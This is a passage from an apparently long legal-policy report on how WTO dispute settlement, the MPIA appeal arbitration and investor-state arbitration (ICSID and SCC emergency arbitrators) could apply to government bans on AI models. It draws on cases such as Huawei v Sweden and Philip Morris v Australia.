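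Panels can still hear cases, but an appeal now stops their reports from taking effect. The DSB normally has to adopt a report within 60 days of its circulation. If the report is appealed, the DSB cannot consider it until the Appellate Body completes the appeal, and the Appellate Body has no members to do so. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The report remains public, but the loser has no duty to comply with it and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

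With no Appellate Body to hear appeals, a government that loses as the defendant can keep its measure by appealing. Appealing doesn't help a losing complainant, which needs the panel's ruling reversed.

### The Inflation Reduction Act case

China's complaint about American clean-energy tax credits shows that a complete victory can now achieve little. China filed it on March 26, 2024, the DSB established the panel that September, and the panel published its ruling on January 30, 2026. The 22 months from filing to ruling were about average.

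The Inflation Reduction Act gave a bonus credit to energy projects that used American steel and iron and a minimum share of American-made components. The United States did not dispute that these conditions broke WTO rules. It raised a public morals defense based on Chinese trade practices that it called unfair.

In *Into the Void*, a South Centre paper, Naidu (2026) explains how the panel tested that claim. The panelists looked for moral reasons in the legislative record and found that officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, had defended the credits as a way to secure energy supplies and build American manufacturing. They also noted that a project using Chinese steel could still claim the basic credit, and that using Canadian or Japanese steel disqualified a project from the bonus just as using Chinese steel did. A judge could test an AI ban the same way, by checking whether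 officials mentioned safety before anyone sued and whether the ban covers domestic models with the same risk.

The United States notified its appeal on February 24. The DSB was due to consider the panel report that day, but its chair took the item off the agenda, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, the WTO's summary of the meeting. At the same meeting, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. American officials argued that the panel had missed an opportunity to address China's efforts to dominate entire industries. USTR, Greer's office, promised to "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs".

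China therefore has a ruling in its favor that it cannot enforce. During the case, Congress ended a separate clean vehicle credit that China had also challenged, but it did so as part of President Trump's 2025 budget law, not in response to the WTO.

The Appellate Body's absence may also have affected how the United States argued its case. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who thought that defenses based on health or the conservation of natural resources would have been more plausible. In Tucker's view, the administration chose "a predictably losing hand" because it disliked the Biden-era climate law. Naidu adds that a government that can appeal into the void hardly needs a good defense. In an AI case, a government could refuse to show the panel its secret test results, lose for lack of evidence, and keep its ban anyway.

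### Delay without an appeal

A ruling can also be held up by milder means, such as the repeated postponements in the dispute over Turkey's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles. The 60-day period for adopting the panel's report would have ended in late September 2026, but the latest postponement extends it to December 17, 142 days after the report was circulated.

China and Turkey may well need the time to reach a settlement. But Turkey is free to appeal into the void, which gives a complainant good reason to accept a delay. It could lose the ruling if it insists on adoption, and waiting preserves some bargaining power. In a dispute over one AI model, a 142-day postponement would take up most or all of a model generation.

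### How governments have used the void

Of the 25 panel reports issued from 2020 to 2022, Pahis found that governments appealed 18 into the void, took two to arbitration and did not appeal the other five. Three of the 25 came from disputes in which the MPIA required the parties to arbitrate any appeal, so the 18 appeals into the void were 82% of the remaining 22. Reich's 80% compliance rate therefore describes a system that no longer exists for most disputes.

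Defendants filed 17 of the 18 appeals. The United States filed eight and India three. The EU, China and Pakistan all belong to the MPIA, and each filed one appeal against a government outside it.

Five of the eight American appeals concerned measures the United States had defended on national security grounds. Four were about tariffs on steel and aluminum, and one was about origin labels for goods from Hong Kong. American restrictions on AI models rest on similar grounds, so the United States would probably appeal a loss over them too.

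Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, gives the latest total, 32 rulings appealed into the void by April 2025. It is a weak source, and its breakdown by country conflicts with Pahis's. At least two more rulings have been appealed since then. In November 2025, Kanth reports, the EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on EU steel duties, and the Inflation Reduction Act appeal came three months later. If the figure of 32 is right and nobody has withdrawn an appeal, the total is at least 34.

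Trade scholars disagree about how much the prospect of an appeal into the void discourages complaints. Bown and Mavroidis (2024) point out that governments filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and think the void must have played a role. Robert Howse argues in IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the system is less broken than people claim, because governments keep bringing cases. Pahis's figures give each side some support. Governments filed only about seven complaints a year from 2020 to 2022, down from an average of 24 before, but 14 of the 22 complaints involved at least one government outside the MPIA. Brazil's current case against the United States does too. Complainants may hope that a panel's criticism will help them negotiate even if the ruling never binds.

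The EU changed its law in 2021, and Brazil in 2022, to allow retaliation without the DSB's permission against a government that appeals a loss to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. These laws give a winner some leverage, but they also bring back the unilateral retaliation that governments created the WTO system to prevent.

### The substitute for the Appellate Body

In April 2020, 19 WTO members, counting the EU as one, created the MPIA as a temporary replacement for the Appellate Body. It is based on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which lets governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. *Reassessing the MPIA* (Grespan 2026), which presents the personal views of a legal adviser to the EU's mission to the WTO, describes the arrangement itself as only a political commitment. The two governments in a dispute become legally bound when they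 sign an agreement to arbitrate any appeal.

Under the procedure Okim and Akpamgbo describe, the parties file their agreement within 60 days of the panel's formation. After the panel finishes its report but before it goes to all members, either party can ask the panel to suspend its work, and then has 20 days to appeal. The suspension keeps the report from reaching the DSB, where the loser could appeal into the void. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hold a hearing between days 30 and 45 and aim to rule within 90 days. Their award binds both sides without a DSB vote.

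The founders wanted to avoid some of the faults the United States had found in the Appellate Body. The arbitrators may decide only what is necessary to resolve the dispute. They can limit the length of submissions and hearings, and can suggest that the parties drop some claims. They can take more than 90 days only if both governments agree.

Arbitrators have decided three appeals so far, all within the limit by Grespan's account. The EU was a party each time.

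The first was between the EU and Turkey, which does not belong to the MPIA. The EU had won a panel ruling against Turkish rules that favored locally made medicines, and Turkey had won one against EU restrictions on steel. Each government could have blocked the ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. In March 2022 they agreed to arbitrate any appeal in both cases, probably as an exchange of concessions, as Pahis suggests. Turkey appealed the medicines ruling on April 25 and lost on July 25. The EU did not appeal the steel ruling. The DSB adopted that report on May 31, and the EU revised its measure some months later.

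The next case concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The EU requested a panel in February 2020, and the panel gave the parties its report in August 2022. Colombia appealed on October 6, and the arbitrators issued their award on December 19, 74 days later. They gave governments slightly more freedom in choosing price data than the panel had, but Colombia still lost. Compliance was still in dispute in 2024, when the EU opened compliance proceedings, arguing that Colombia's revised duties still broke the rules.

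The most recent award, on July 21, 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that barred owners of telecommunications patents from suing in other countries. The EU had complained in February 2022. A panel mostly sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed it on the main point, and China had 90 days to comply. At the time, Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, called the MPIA a "novel solution" to the Appellate Body's paralysis. The case took 41 months from complaint to award, including three for the appeal.

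The EU had meanwhile filed a second complaint about Chinese patent rulings, over courts setting worldwide royalty rates. It first asked for a panel in February 2026, 13 months after filing, and China blocked the request. The MPIA speeds up appeals but does not shorten delays before the panel starts work.

The MPIA may mainly affect disputes that nobody appeals. In April 2022 a panel ruled that Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados, which it had justified as protection against a plant disease, lacked sufficient scientific evidence. Because Costa Rica belongs to the MPIA, it could not block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. It accepted the ruling and agreed to change its rules. The case is a small but relevant precedent for AI because a government gave way on a measure it had defended as a safety precaution.

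Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, looked for a broader effect by tracking the trade measures that pairs of countries impose on each other, and found evidence that the MPIA already deters such measures among its members and that this effect is growing. Governments that join may already have been more inclined to follow the rules, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of joining.

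The MPIA has grown to 62 members, counting the EU and each of its 27 states separately, and covers 60.4% of world trade. Cambodia joined most recently, in September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reported. China was a founding member, Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The member list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), issued in March, also includes Canada, Australia, Brazil, Singapore and Malaysia. The United States, India, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey, Taiwan, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

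A new agreement on electronic commerce could extend binding appeals to more digital disputes. Sixty-seven WTO members plan to apply it among themselves once 45 have ratified it, and Grespan says it provides for MPIA-style appeals by default while the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. But the text negotiators settled in 2024 left out source code and cross-border data flows, the subjects most likely to matter in an AI dispute.

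### Talks about repairing the system

Governments have been trying to restore a working appeal system since 2019. That year New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles to meet the American objections, but the United States did not accept them. In 2022 trade ministers promised a fully functioning system by 2024. Informal talks produced a long draft, but the formal talks that followed in 2024 did not settle the future of appeals. In a policy brief for the Indian think tank RIS, Kaushik and Renu say that little has happened since December 2024.

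Dispute settlement had slipped down the agenda by the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Naidu lists the four subjects of the reform talks that followed as decision-making, development, foundational issues and a "level playing field". According to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, even the EU, the main force behind the MPIA, mentioned dispute settlement only in a footnote to its proposed work program, where it said talks should resume "when the conditions are right".

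Brazil has proposed a smaller first step, a political commitment not to appeal panel rulings while the Appellate Body is unable to hear cases. The United States, by contrast, wants each government to be the sole judge of whether its own security measures are justified. If other members accepted that, panels could no longer review most of the AI restrictions in dispute, even with a working Appellate Body.

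At the DSB's meeting on November 24, 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's seats. The United States refused again, saying it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform. Colombia replied that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, whatever happens in the reform talks.

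The chair also reported on an information session of October 27, at which members discussed alternatives to litigation and ways to make panel reports final. If panel reports were final, the losing government could no longer avoid the ruling by appealing, and cases would be about four months shorter on average. But nobody could correct a panel's legal mistakes, which is a serious drawback in a field as new as AI. Pairs of governments can already agree not to appeal, as Indonesia and Vietnam did in 2019 for as long as the Appellate Body could not hear appeals.

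WTO members can amend the Dispute Settlement Understanding only by consensus, so a change for all members needs the consent of the United States. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), Sumana and former Appellate Body chair Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

### Which AI powers a ruling would bind

The MPIA applies only when both governments in a dispute belong to it, so one complainant can obtain a binding ruling on a measure when another cannot. The outcomes in the table apply when the complainant wins before the panel and the parties make no special agreement about appeals.

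| AI safety measure | Complainant | Could the loser appeal into the void? |
|---|---|---|
| An American order like the one against Fable 5 | Canada or Britain | Yes |
| China's planned limits on exporting large models | EU, Britain or Japan | No |
| China's planned limits on exporting large models | United States | Yes |
| The EU's draft Cybersecurity Act | China | No |
| The EU's AI Act | United States | Yes |
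| An Indian or South Korean ban on a foreign model | Any other member | Yes |

China and the EU could get a binding ruling on each other's AI rules, which they are already arguing about in WTO committees. No complainant could currently get a binding ruling against the United States without its agreement.

This freedom works against the United States when it is the one complaining. If China, India or the EU shut out an American model, the American government could win before a panel, but the other side could then block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions. The EU might offer to arbitrate instead, as it repeatedly did with Indonesia, but the United States would then have to accept the kind of binding appeal it has avoided since 2019. It can still threaten tariffs, which Greer prefers anyway. American AI companies would have to rely on their government's willingness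 to use that threat for them.

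## Investor-state arbitration over technology and safety bans

A company that can sue under an investment treaty does not need its government's help, but it will probably wait longer for a ruling than a government does at the WTO. Cases at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, last 47 months on average from registration to conclusion, according to the World Bank's *Reaching Further, Working Closer*. AI developers would go through at least nine model generations in that time. But the delay does less harm than at the WTO, because a company that wins can collect money for sales it has already lost.

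### From the first letter to the award

The company first notifies the government of the dispute in writing. It must then allow time for a settlement, which is three months under the treaty between China and Sweden and six months under many others. After that, it can file a request for arbitration, and the two sides choose the arbitrators.

The tribunal must establish that it has jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty covers both the claimant and its investment. Governments often ask it to decide this in a separate first phase, which ends weak cases early but lengthens the others. If the case continues, the tribunal decides whether the government broke the treaty and, if so, what it owes.

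Under ICSID's rules, the losing side has 120 days after the award to request annulment. A new three-member committee can annul the award for serious faults, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers, but cannot correct ordinary legal mistakes. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of cases kept by the UN's trade and development body, includes three in which committees upheld awards, 22, 26 and 31 months after the awards were issued.

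### Which developers have a treaty

The United States and China have no investment treaty, so investors from one country cannot bring treaty claims against the other. Chinese developers are much better placed to bring claims in Europe. Every EU member except Ireland has an investment treaty with China, and most of these treaties allow arbitration, according to EU Reporter's *EU Cybersecurity Act could expose member states to costly investment treaty claims*.

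Christoph Schreuer, a specialist in investment law, assesses the EU's draft Cybersecurity Act in his opinion *Legal Consequences of a Conflict between European Law and Member States* (2026). He argues that a member state that excluded a Chinese supplier because EU law required it would still owe compensation if the exclusion broke the state's investment treaty with China. Ending these treaties would not soon remove that liability, because most would protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years. The law firm that commissioned the opinion also represents Huawei against Sweden, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

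American developers have less protection in Europe. The United States has investment treaties with nine EU members, all in central and eastern Europe, and none with France, Germany or Ireland. EU developers can hardly ever use investment treaties against other EU members, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that investor-state arbitration under treaties between members conflicts with EU law. In 2023, American and Canadian investors lost the right to bring new claims against each other's governments under the North American trade agreement.

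Nobody had an obvious treaty claim over the shutdown of Fable 5. Anthropic could not bring a treaty claim against its own government, and the British and Canadian customers who lost access had no investment in the United States.

Some companies can gain more options by invoking terms from other treaties. Many treaties contain a most-favored-nation clause, which requires the host state to treat covered investors as well as it treats investors from any third country. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court interpreted one such clause as covering dispute settlement, so the investor could use a second treaty's arbitration clause and bring its case in Stockholm (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*, 2026).

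### Whether offering a model abroad is an investment

Investment treaties protect investors, while exporters must rely on trade law. To decide whether something is an investment, ICSID tribunals commonly look for a contribution of money or assets, some risk, a certain duration, and a benefit to the host state's economy. A data center abroad would meet all four criteria, while subscriptions sold over the internet might meet none.

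Between these extremes, the result would depend on what the developer has in the host state. Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, thinks a developer arguably has an investment if the state makes it obtain a license or install servers before it can offer its model. Lightfoot and colleagues think local users and revenue might be enough. They cite a tribunal that treated a French bank's loans to Dominican borrowers as investments in the Dominican Republic, although the bank paid out the money from France.

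One less encouraging ruling involved the drug maker Apotex, which made medicines in Canada and did extensive work to meet American regulations before selling them in the United States. The tribunal found that this was ordinary cross-border trade rather than an investment. A developer that trains a model at home, adapts it to another country's safety rules and serves it from its own data centers is in a similar position. No tribunal has yet decided whether digital assets such as source code and user data qualify as investments.

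A company's own statements can also weaken its claim. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked the service anyway. Italy has an investment treaty with China, but that reply would have made it hard for DeepSeek to persuade arbitrators that it had invested in Italy.

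### Fair treatment and expropriation

Eftekhar discusses two claims that AI companies could make. The broader one is that a government has denied them fair and equitable treatment, a standard that forbids arbitrary or discriminatory conduct and, according to many tribunals, protects an investor's legitimate expectations. In Eftekhar's example, a developer invests in a country that has no AI rules. The government later classifies the developer's work as high-risk, and the developer faces compliance costs it had not planned for. The developer then argues that the government has disrupted the legal framework it relied on.

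This argument is becoming weaker. Tribunals accept that investors must expect some regulation, and a company investing in AI in 2026 can hardly claim it did not foresee safety rules. The company would have a stronger case if the government had licensed its model and then banned it without a hearing. If Commerce had sent its June letter to a foreign developer with a protected investment, the developer could have challenged the 90 minutes' notice and the lack of public reasons.

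Lightfoot and colleagues observe that arbitrators tend to look more closely at whether a government acted fairly than at whether it reached the right result. This would make AI cases easier to decide, since a tribunal could rule on a rushed ban without determining how dangerous the model was. But a government could then have to pay compensation for a ban that was justified on safety grounds.

The other claim is indirect expropriation, in which a government destroys most of the value of a company's property without taking it. Eftekhar cites a transparency rule that forces a developer to reveal its algorithms, which others could then copy. Tribunals require a "substantial deprivation" of the investment's value. A ban on a single model would rarely meet that test, because the developer would keep its local business and could offer its next model. An order to leave the country might meet it.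 In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all operations there on national security grounds. Hikvision went to court and threatened a treaty claim, according to White & Case.

Governments can answer both claims by arguing that they used their ordinary power to protect the public. A proportionate measure, adopted in good faith and without discrimination, generally does not breach a treaty even if it costs an investor money. Some treaties also contain a security exception, but tribunals have applied them unpredictably. When India canceled a satellite spectrum contract on security grounds, two groups of investors sued under different treaties. One tribunal rejected India's security defense, while the other accepted that security concerns accounted for 60% of the decision and reduced the damages.

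### Philip Morris and Australia's cigarette packs

Philip Morris's case against Australia, which contributed to New Zealand's delay in adopting plain packaging, also shows how long arbitrators can spend on jurisdiction. Australia announced its packaging law in April 2010. In February 2011, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. The subsidiary gave notice of a dispute that June and filed its claim on November 21, the day the Australian parliament passed the law.

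Philip Morris argued that Australia had expropriated its trademarks and treated it unfairly. It asked the tribunal to order Australia to suspend the law or pay compensation. Plain packs became compulsory in December 2012. The tribunal dismissed the claim on December 17, 2015, after 49 months of proceedings, without considering whether the law was justified. It found that Philip Morris had abused the treaty by rearranging its ownership when it could already foresee the dispute.

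The two sides argued about costs until 2017. Australia had spent about A$24 million on its defense and recovered roughly half. The ruling means AI companies have to acquire treaty protection early. A Chinese supplier could face the same objection if it moved its European business to a better-protected subsidiary now that the draft Cybersecurity Act is public.

Philip Morris also sued Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules, and that tribunal did reach the merits. It ruled for Uruguay in July 2016, more than six years after the company filed, and gave health authorities considerable freedom to judge what protection the public needed. Together, the cases suggest that a government with sound evidence for an AI restriction would have a good chance of winning but have to defend itself for years.

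### Huawei and Sweden's 5G networks

Huawei's case is closer to an AI dispute because it concerns a ban on a foreign technology supplier. On October 20, 2020, Sweden's telecom regulator barred winners of a coming 5G frequency auction from installing equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company, in the central functions of their new networks. By January 1, 2025, the winners also had to remove such equipment from any existing infrastructure they used for 5G. The regulator acted on advice from Sweden's security police and armed forces.

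Huawei's Swedish subsidiary went to court on November 5, and the court suspended the ban four days later. An appeals court lifted the suspension on December 16. The regulator held the auction on January 19, 2021, and issued licenses that run until the end of 2045. Huawei then lost its court challenge in June 2021 and again on appeal, as TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reported.

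Huawei notified Sweden of a treaty dispute on December 31, 2020. It could have filed a claim after three months but negotiated for a year. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (January 7, 2022) estimates its lost revenue for 2021–25 at 5.2 billion kronor, or about €520 million. Huawei accuses Sweden of discrimination, unfair treatment and expropriation, and says the authorities never substantiated their security concerns. It asks for compensation and a declaration that Sweden broke the treaty, but does not specifically ask the tribunal to lift the ban.

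The tribunal issued its first procedural order on June 27, 2022. Sweden asked for a separate phase for its preliminary objections, but the arbitrators refused in April 2023 because they found the objections too closely tied to the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The hearing ran from November 25 to December 5, 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set May 9, 2025 as the deadline for the last briefs.

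No award had become public by early December 2026, almost five years after Huawei filed its request and 19 months after that deadline. A 2026 White & Case analysis described the case as under way, and the latest document in the International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden* dates from December 2024. The tribunal could have ruled confidentially, but news of such a prominent decision would probably have leaked.

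By the time the hearing on Huawei's claim against Sweden ended, Swedish operators had less than a month left to remove the company's equipment. They had bought their 5G networks from its competitors years earlier. Huawei can still benefit from a ruling because its claim is for money and the operators' licenses last 25 years. The developer of a banned AI model would have a similar claim for past losses, but its future losses would be much smaller unless the government also banned its later models.

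A Danish case about similar equipment moved faster. In 2023, Denmark's cybersecurity authority ordered TDC Net, a Danish network company, to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fiber network. In June 2026, a Copenhagen court ruled that the order went beyond the regulations and that the state owed the company $12 million (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). TDC had sought 195 million kroner plus interest, more than twice the award (Høberg and Mortensen, 2026, *TDC kræver erstatning efter skilsmisse fra Huawei*). The claimant was a customer of the banned supplier, like Legion LegalTech in the Fable 5 dispute, and did not need a treaty to bring its claim.

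### Average length and the expedited track

Huawei's case has lasted longer than average, but not extraordinarily so. A 2021 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy, which also covered cases outside ICSID, found that proceedings averaged about four and a half years. ICSID's average of 47 months probably includes cases that settled early. Claims based on a contract with the state are somewhat faster, at 40 months, so a developer that supplies a foreign government might do better to rely on its contract.

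ICSID has also become busier. It administered a record 363 cases in the year to June 2026 and concluded 83, according to ICSID.

ICSID's 2022 rules added an expedited track. The tribunal holds its first session within 30 days of being formed. The parties then file in turn, with 60 days for each main brief and 40 days for each reply. The hearing follows within 60 days, and the award within another 120. These limits total 410 days, and appointing the arbitrators brings the process to about 15 months. That is less than a third of the average case length but still spans at least three generations of AI models.

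Both sides must agree to use the expedited track, and few parties seem to have done so. A government defending a ban has little reason to agree, since it gains from delay. It might consent if it were confident of winning and wanted to save on legal fees. States could solve this problem by consenting in advance in their treaties, at least for disputes over AI restrictions.

### What the money is worth

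In the year to June 2026, ICSID tribunals awarded no damages in 70% of the cases they decided, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). That share was unusually high; the average over ICSID's history is 55%. Investors who win usually receive only part of what they claimed, most often 26–50%, according to Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states*.

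In the 2021 study, legal costs averaged $6.4 million for investors and $4.7 million for governments. Suppose a developer has the historical 45% chance of winning damages and would then receive 38% of its claim, the middle of the most common range. Each $100 million claimed would be worth about $17 million on average, so the developer would have to claim roughly $37 million just to cover its legal costs, ignoring interest and any costs the government has to reimburse. At the latest year's 30% success rate, it would have to claim about $56 million. A few months of lost sales of one model in a small country might not come to that much.

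A developer that wins its case may still have to pursue the government for payment. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts, but this duty covers only the money owed, so a developer could not use it to get a ban lifted. Most governments are thought to pay or settle eventually, although there is no complete public record. Spain has resisted paying a series of awards over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies, including one in a case that the Japanese company Eurus Energy brought in 2016. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that a federal judge in Washington has entered judgment for Blasket, an investment company that now holds the Eurus claim. Blasket still has to find Spanish assets that it can lawfully seize.

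Compensation paid years later may be enough for a large developer that can keep selling elsewhere. But a start-up that depends on the banned model may fail before the tribunal issues its award, and customers who lost access get nothing.

Compensation benefits the public by leaving the safety measure in place. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, and the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought a claim for €4.7 billion in 2012. UNCTAD lists a settlement of €1.425 billion in 2021, and Germany still closed the plants. Germany's constitutional court had also ruled that the government owed the operators compensation, so arbitration was only one source of pressure to pay. If arbitrators wrongly ruled against an AI ban, the ruling would cost taxpayers money but would not put a dangerous model back on the market.

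The prospect of paying damages can also add to regulatory chill, but the effect of a threatened claim on a government is hard to measure because companies usually apply other pressure at the same time. In September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. Lightfoot and colleagues report that the company threatened an $8 billion claim. The government suspended its order that November, but by then China had cut off exports of Nexperia's chips, which European carmakers needed.

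### Interim orders from an ordinary tribunal

A company can ask an ICSID tribunal for provisional measures (interim relief). The ICSID Convention only lets a tribunal "recommend" these measures, but tribunals generally treat them as binding. The 2022 rules require a decision within 30 days of the last submission on the request. If the company files the request before the tribunal exists, ICSID can have the two sides exchange briefs while they choose the arbitrators.

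The wait for a tribunal is the main obstacle. Huawei's tribunal issued its first order more than five months after the company filed its claim. At that pace, with the three-month settlement period and another month for a decision, a developer would get an interim ruling about nine months after its first letter, when the banned model would already be out of date.

Tribunals reached different decisions on requests for interim orders in two oil disputes with Ecuador. The American company Occidental asked in October 2006 for orders protecting its claim to an oil concession that Ecuador had taken over. The arbitrators refused ten months later, partly because money could compensate the company if it won. Perenco, a French-British oil company, asked in February 2009 for protection against a tax on its profits, and 11 weeks later the tribunal recommended that Ecuador stop collecting it. Ecuador kept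 seizing the company's oil and took over its fields that July. Perenco received its final award in 2019.

An AI developer would face the same difficulty as Occidental, because money can repair the loss of subscriptions and licensing fees. It would have to show that damages would come too late or fall short, for instance because it would go bankrupt or permanently lose its place in the market. Even then, the arbitrators would have to weigh that harm against the danger of suspending a safety measure before they had heard the evidence.

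## Emergency arbitrators and orders against states within days

Under a small number of investment treaties, a company can get an order against a government within about a week, long before a full tribunal is formed. All the known orders come from the Arbitration Institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC). Its emergency arbitrators usually meet their deadlines, and in most treaty cases they have given the investor at least part of what it asked for. It is much less clear that governments obey the orders.

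### From the application to the order

The SCC added emergency arbitrators to its rules in 2010. An investor can ask for one until the SCC refers the main case to a tribunal, and most apply before starting a main case. In the application, the investor summarizes the dispute, states what order it wants and why, and identifies the treaty clause that allows arbitration under SCC rules. The fee is €20,000, of which €16,000 goes to the arbitrator.

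SCC staff watch a dedicated email address for applications, including on evenings and weekends. They forward the application to the government. Unless the SCC clearly lacks jurisdiction, its board tries to appoint an arbitrator within 24 hours. It did so in all ten treaty cases that Pirozhkin (2020) examined in *Emergency arbitrator's decisions in Investment Treaty Disputes at the SCC*. A party that doubts the arbitrator's impartiality must object within 24 hours of learning the reason for doubt.

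The institute then refers the application to the arbitrator, who has five days to decide. The arbitrator usually begins with a conference call to set a timetable. The government answers in writing, the two sides may exchange short replies, and the arbitrator rules with or without a second call. The board can extend the deadline if the arbitrator gives a reason.

The order binds both sides immediately, but it lapses if the investor does not start the main arbitration within 30 days or the case does not reach a full tribunal within 90 days. The emergency arbitrator's decision and reasoning do not bind the tribunal, which can revoke the order at any time. Otherwise the order can last until the final award.

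### The five tests

The SCC's rules let an arbitrator grant any interim measure "it deems appropriate" and do not say when one is appropriate. Emergency arbitrators have therefore borrowed most of their tests from the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template for national arbitration statutes drafted by the UN's trade law commission. Pirozhkin identifies five:

- **Apparent jurisdiction:** at first sight, the treaty covers the investor and its investment, and the state has agreed to arbitrate under SCC rules.
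- **Apparent merit:** the investor has a reasonable possibility of winning the main case.
- **Urgency:** the harm is likely to happen before a full tribunal could prevent it.
- **Irreparable harm:** damages could not adequately make up for the loss.
- **Proportionality:** the harm to the investor without an order substantially outweighs the harm to the state from one.

Arbitrators disagree most about irreparable harm. In 2016 two Russian companies, Evrobalt and Kompozit, asked for protection against the National Bank of Moldova. The central bank had decided that each was acting in concert with other shareholders of a large commercial bank and that together they had acquired a substantial stake without permission. It had suspended their voting rights and ordered them to sell their shares within three months.

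On May 30, one emergency arbitrator refused Evrobalt's request because its loss would be purely economic and Moldova could compensate it. On June 14, another granted Kompozit's request, reasoning that serious harm was enough and that compensation for the shares might fall short of their market value. According to a Transnational Dispute Management summary, this order stopped the forced sale but left the voting rights suspended. CIS Arbitration's *Opposite Results in Two SCC Emergency Arbitrations* compares the two decisions. Emergency arbitrators do not have to follow one another's decisions, so an AI developer whose losses were mainly financial could not predict which view its arbitrator would take.

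### How often investors succeed

The ten treaty decisions from 2014 to 2019 each took between three and nine days from referral, with an average of 5.5. Arbitrators granted all or part of the request in six of the ten cases. The government did not take part in six of the ten.

Wolters Kluwer's *Emergency Relief in Investment Arbitration*, published in 2026, counts nine grants of relief, in whole or part, among 14 known decisions. Four of the decisions have come since 2019. Two were in a dispute over Moldova's main airport, one refusing relief and the other partly granting it. A claim against Poland failed for lack of jurisdiction in 2024, and one against Armenia partly succeeded in 2025. Adding the two new grants to Pirozhkin's six gives only eight. Neither source gives the outcome of every case, so the difference is unexplained, though they may have classified a partial order differently.

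The 14 decisions involved only seven defendant countries. Moldova was the defendant in five; Ukraine, Georgia and Poland in two each; and Armenia, Mongolia and Benin in one each. None of these countries is a leading AI power, so the decisions provide little evidence of how the United States, China or a large EU member would respond to such an order.

Companies use the procedure against each other more often than against governments. The SCC had received 67 applications of all kinds by the end of 2025 (Lowther and Hummelmose, 2026, *SCC Practice Note*). Nine of the 11 received in 2023–25 were commercial. Arbitrators granted two of those nine in full and two in part, and refused five. They found a risk of irreparable harm in only three.

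The commercial cases show that the institute can keep issuing emergency decisions within days. In 2023–25 these decisions took 5.3 days on average, and eight of the ten that Lowther and Hummelmose timed came within five days, compared with 54% in 2019–22.

### Moldova: three disputes and little obedience

The first known treaty case involved TSIKInvest, a Russian company that owned 4.16% of the Moldovan bank Victoriabank. In February 2014 the National Bank of Moldova found that TSIKInvest and three other shareholders were acting in concert and together held 10.43% without having obtained permission. The National Bank suspended their voting rights and gave them until May 5 to sell their shares. A Moldovan court refused to suspend the decision.

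TSIKInvest applied to the SCC on April 23. The SCC's *Emergency Decision on Interim Measures* (2014) describes the six days that followed. On April 24 the institute appointed Kaj Hobér as emergency arbitrator, and he gave Moldova until the next day to respond. When Moldova sent nothing, Hobér gave it another chance to respond on April 26. He questioned the company on April 27 and received its answers the next day. On April 29 he ordered Moldova to suspend the central bank's decision until the end of the main case.

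Hobér found that the central bank did not appear to have presented concrete evidence of collusion, and that a forced sale would permanently deprive the company of its rights as a shareholder. He thought the harm to Moldova from an order "ought to be limited", and the government had not told him otherwise.

That assumption may have been too optimistic. Svetlicinii's *Emergency Arbitration in the Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases* describes an investigation by Kroll, a firm the Moldovan government hired in 2015, into three other banks that had nearly collapsed. Kroll found that buyers presumed to be acting together had kept their stakes below 5% to avoid the central bank's checks, and that the banks had then made 13.3 billion lei in allegedly fraudulent loans. These findings came too late for Hobér, but they were public by the time of the Evrobalt and Kompozit cases, and the arbitrators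 there did not consider them either. Moldova had stayed away from those proceedings too. If a government failed to defend an AI restriction, the arbitrator could similarly underestimate the danger to the public.

There seems to be no public record of whether Moldova obeyed Hobér's order. TSIKInvest started its main case but did not pay the fees, so the SCC closed it. No tribunal reviewed the order, which would have lapsed by late July under the 90-day rule.

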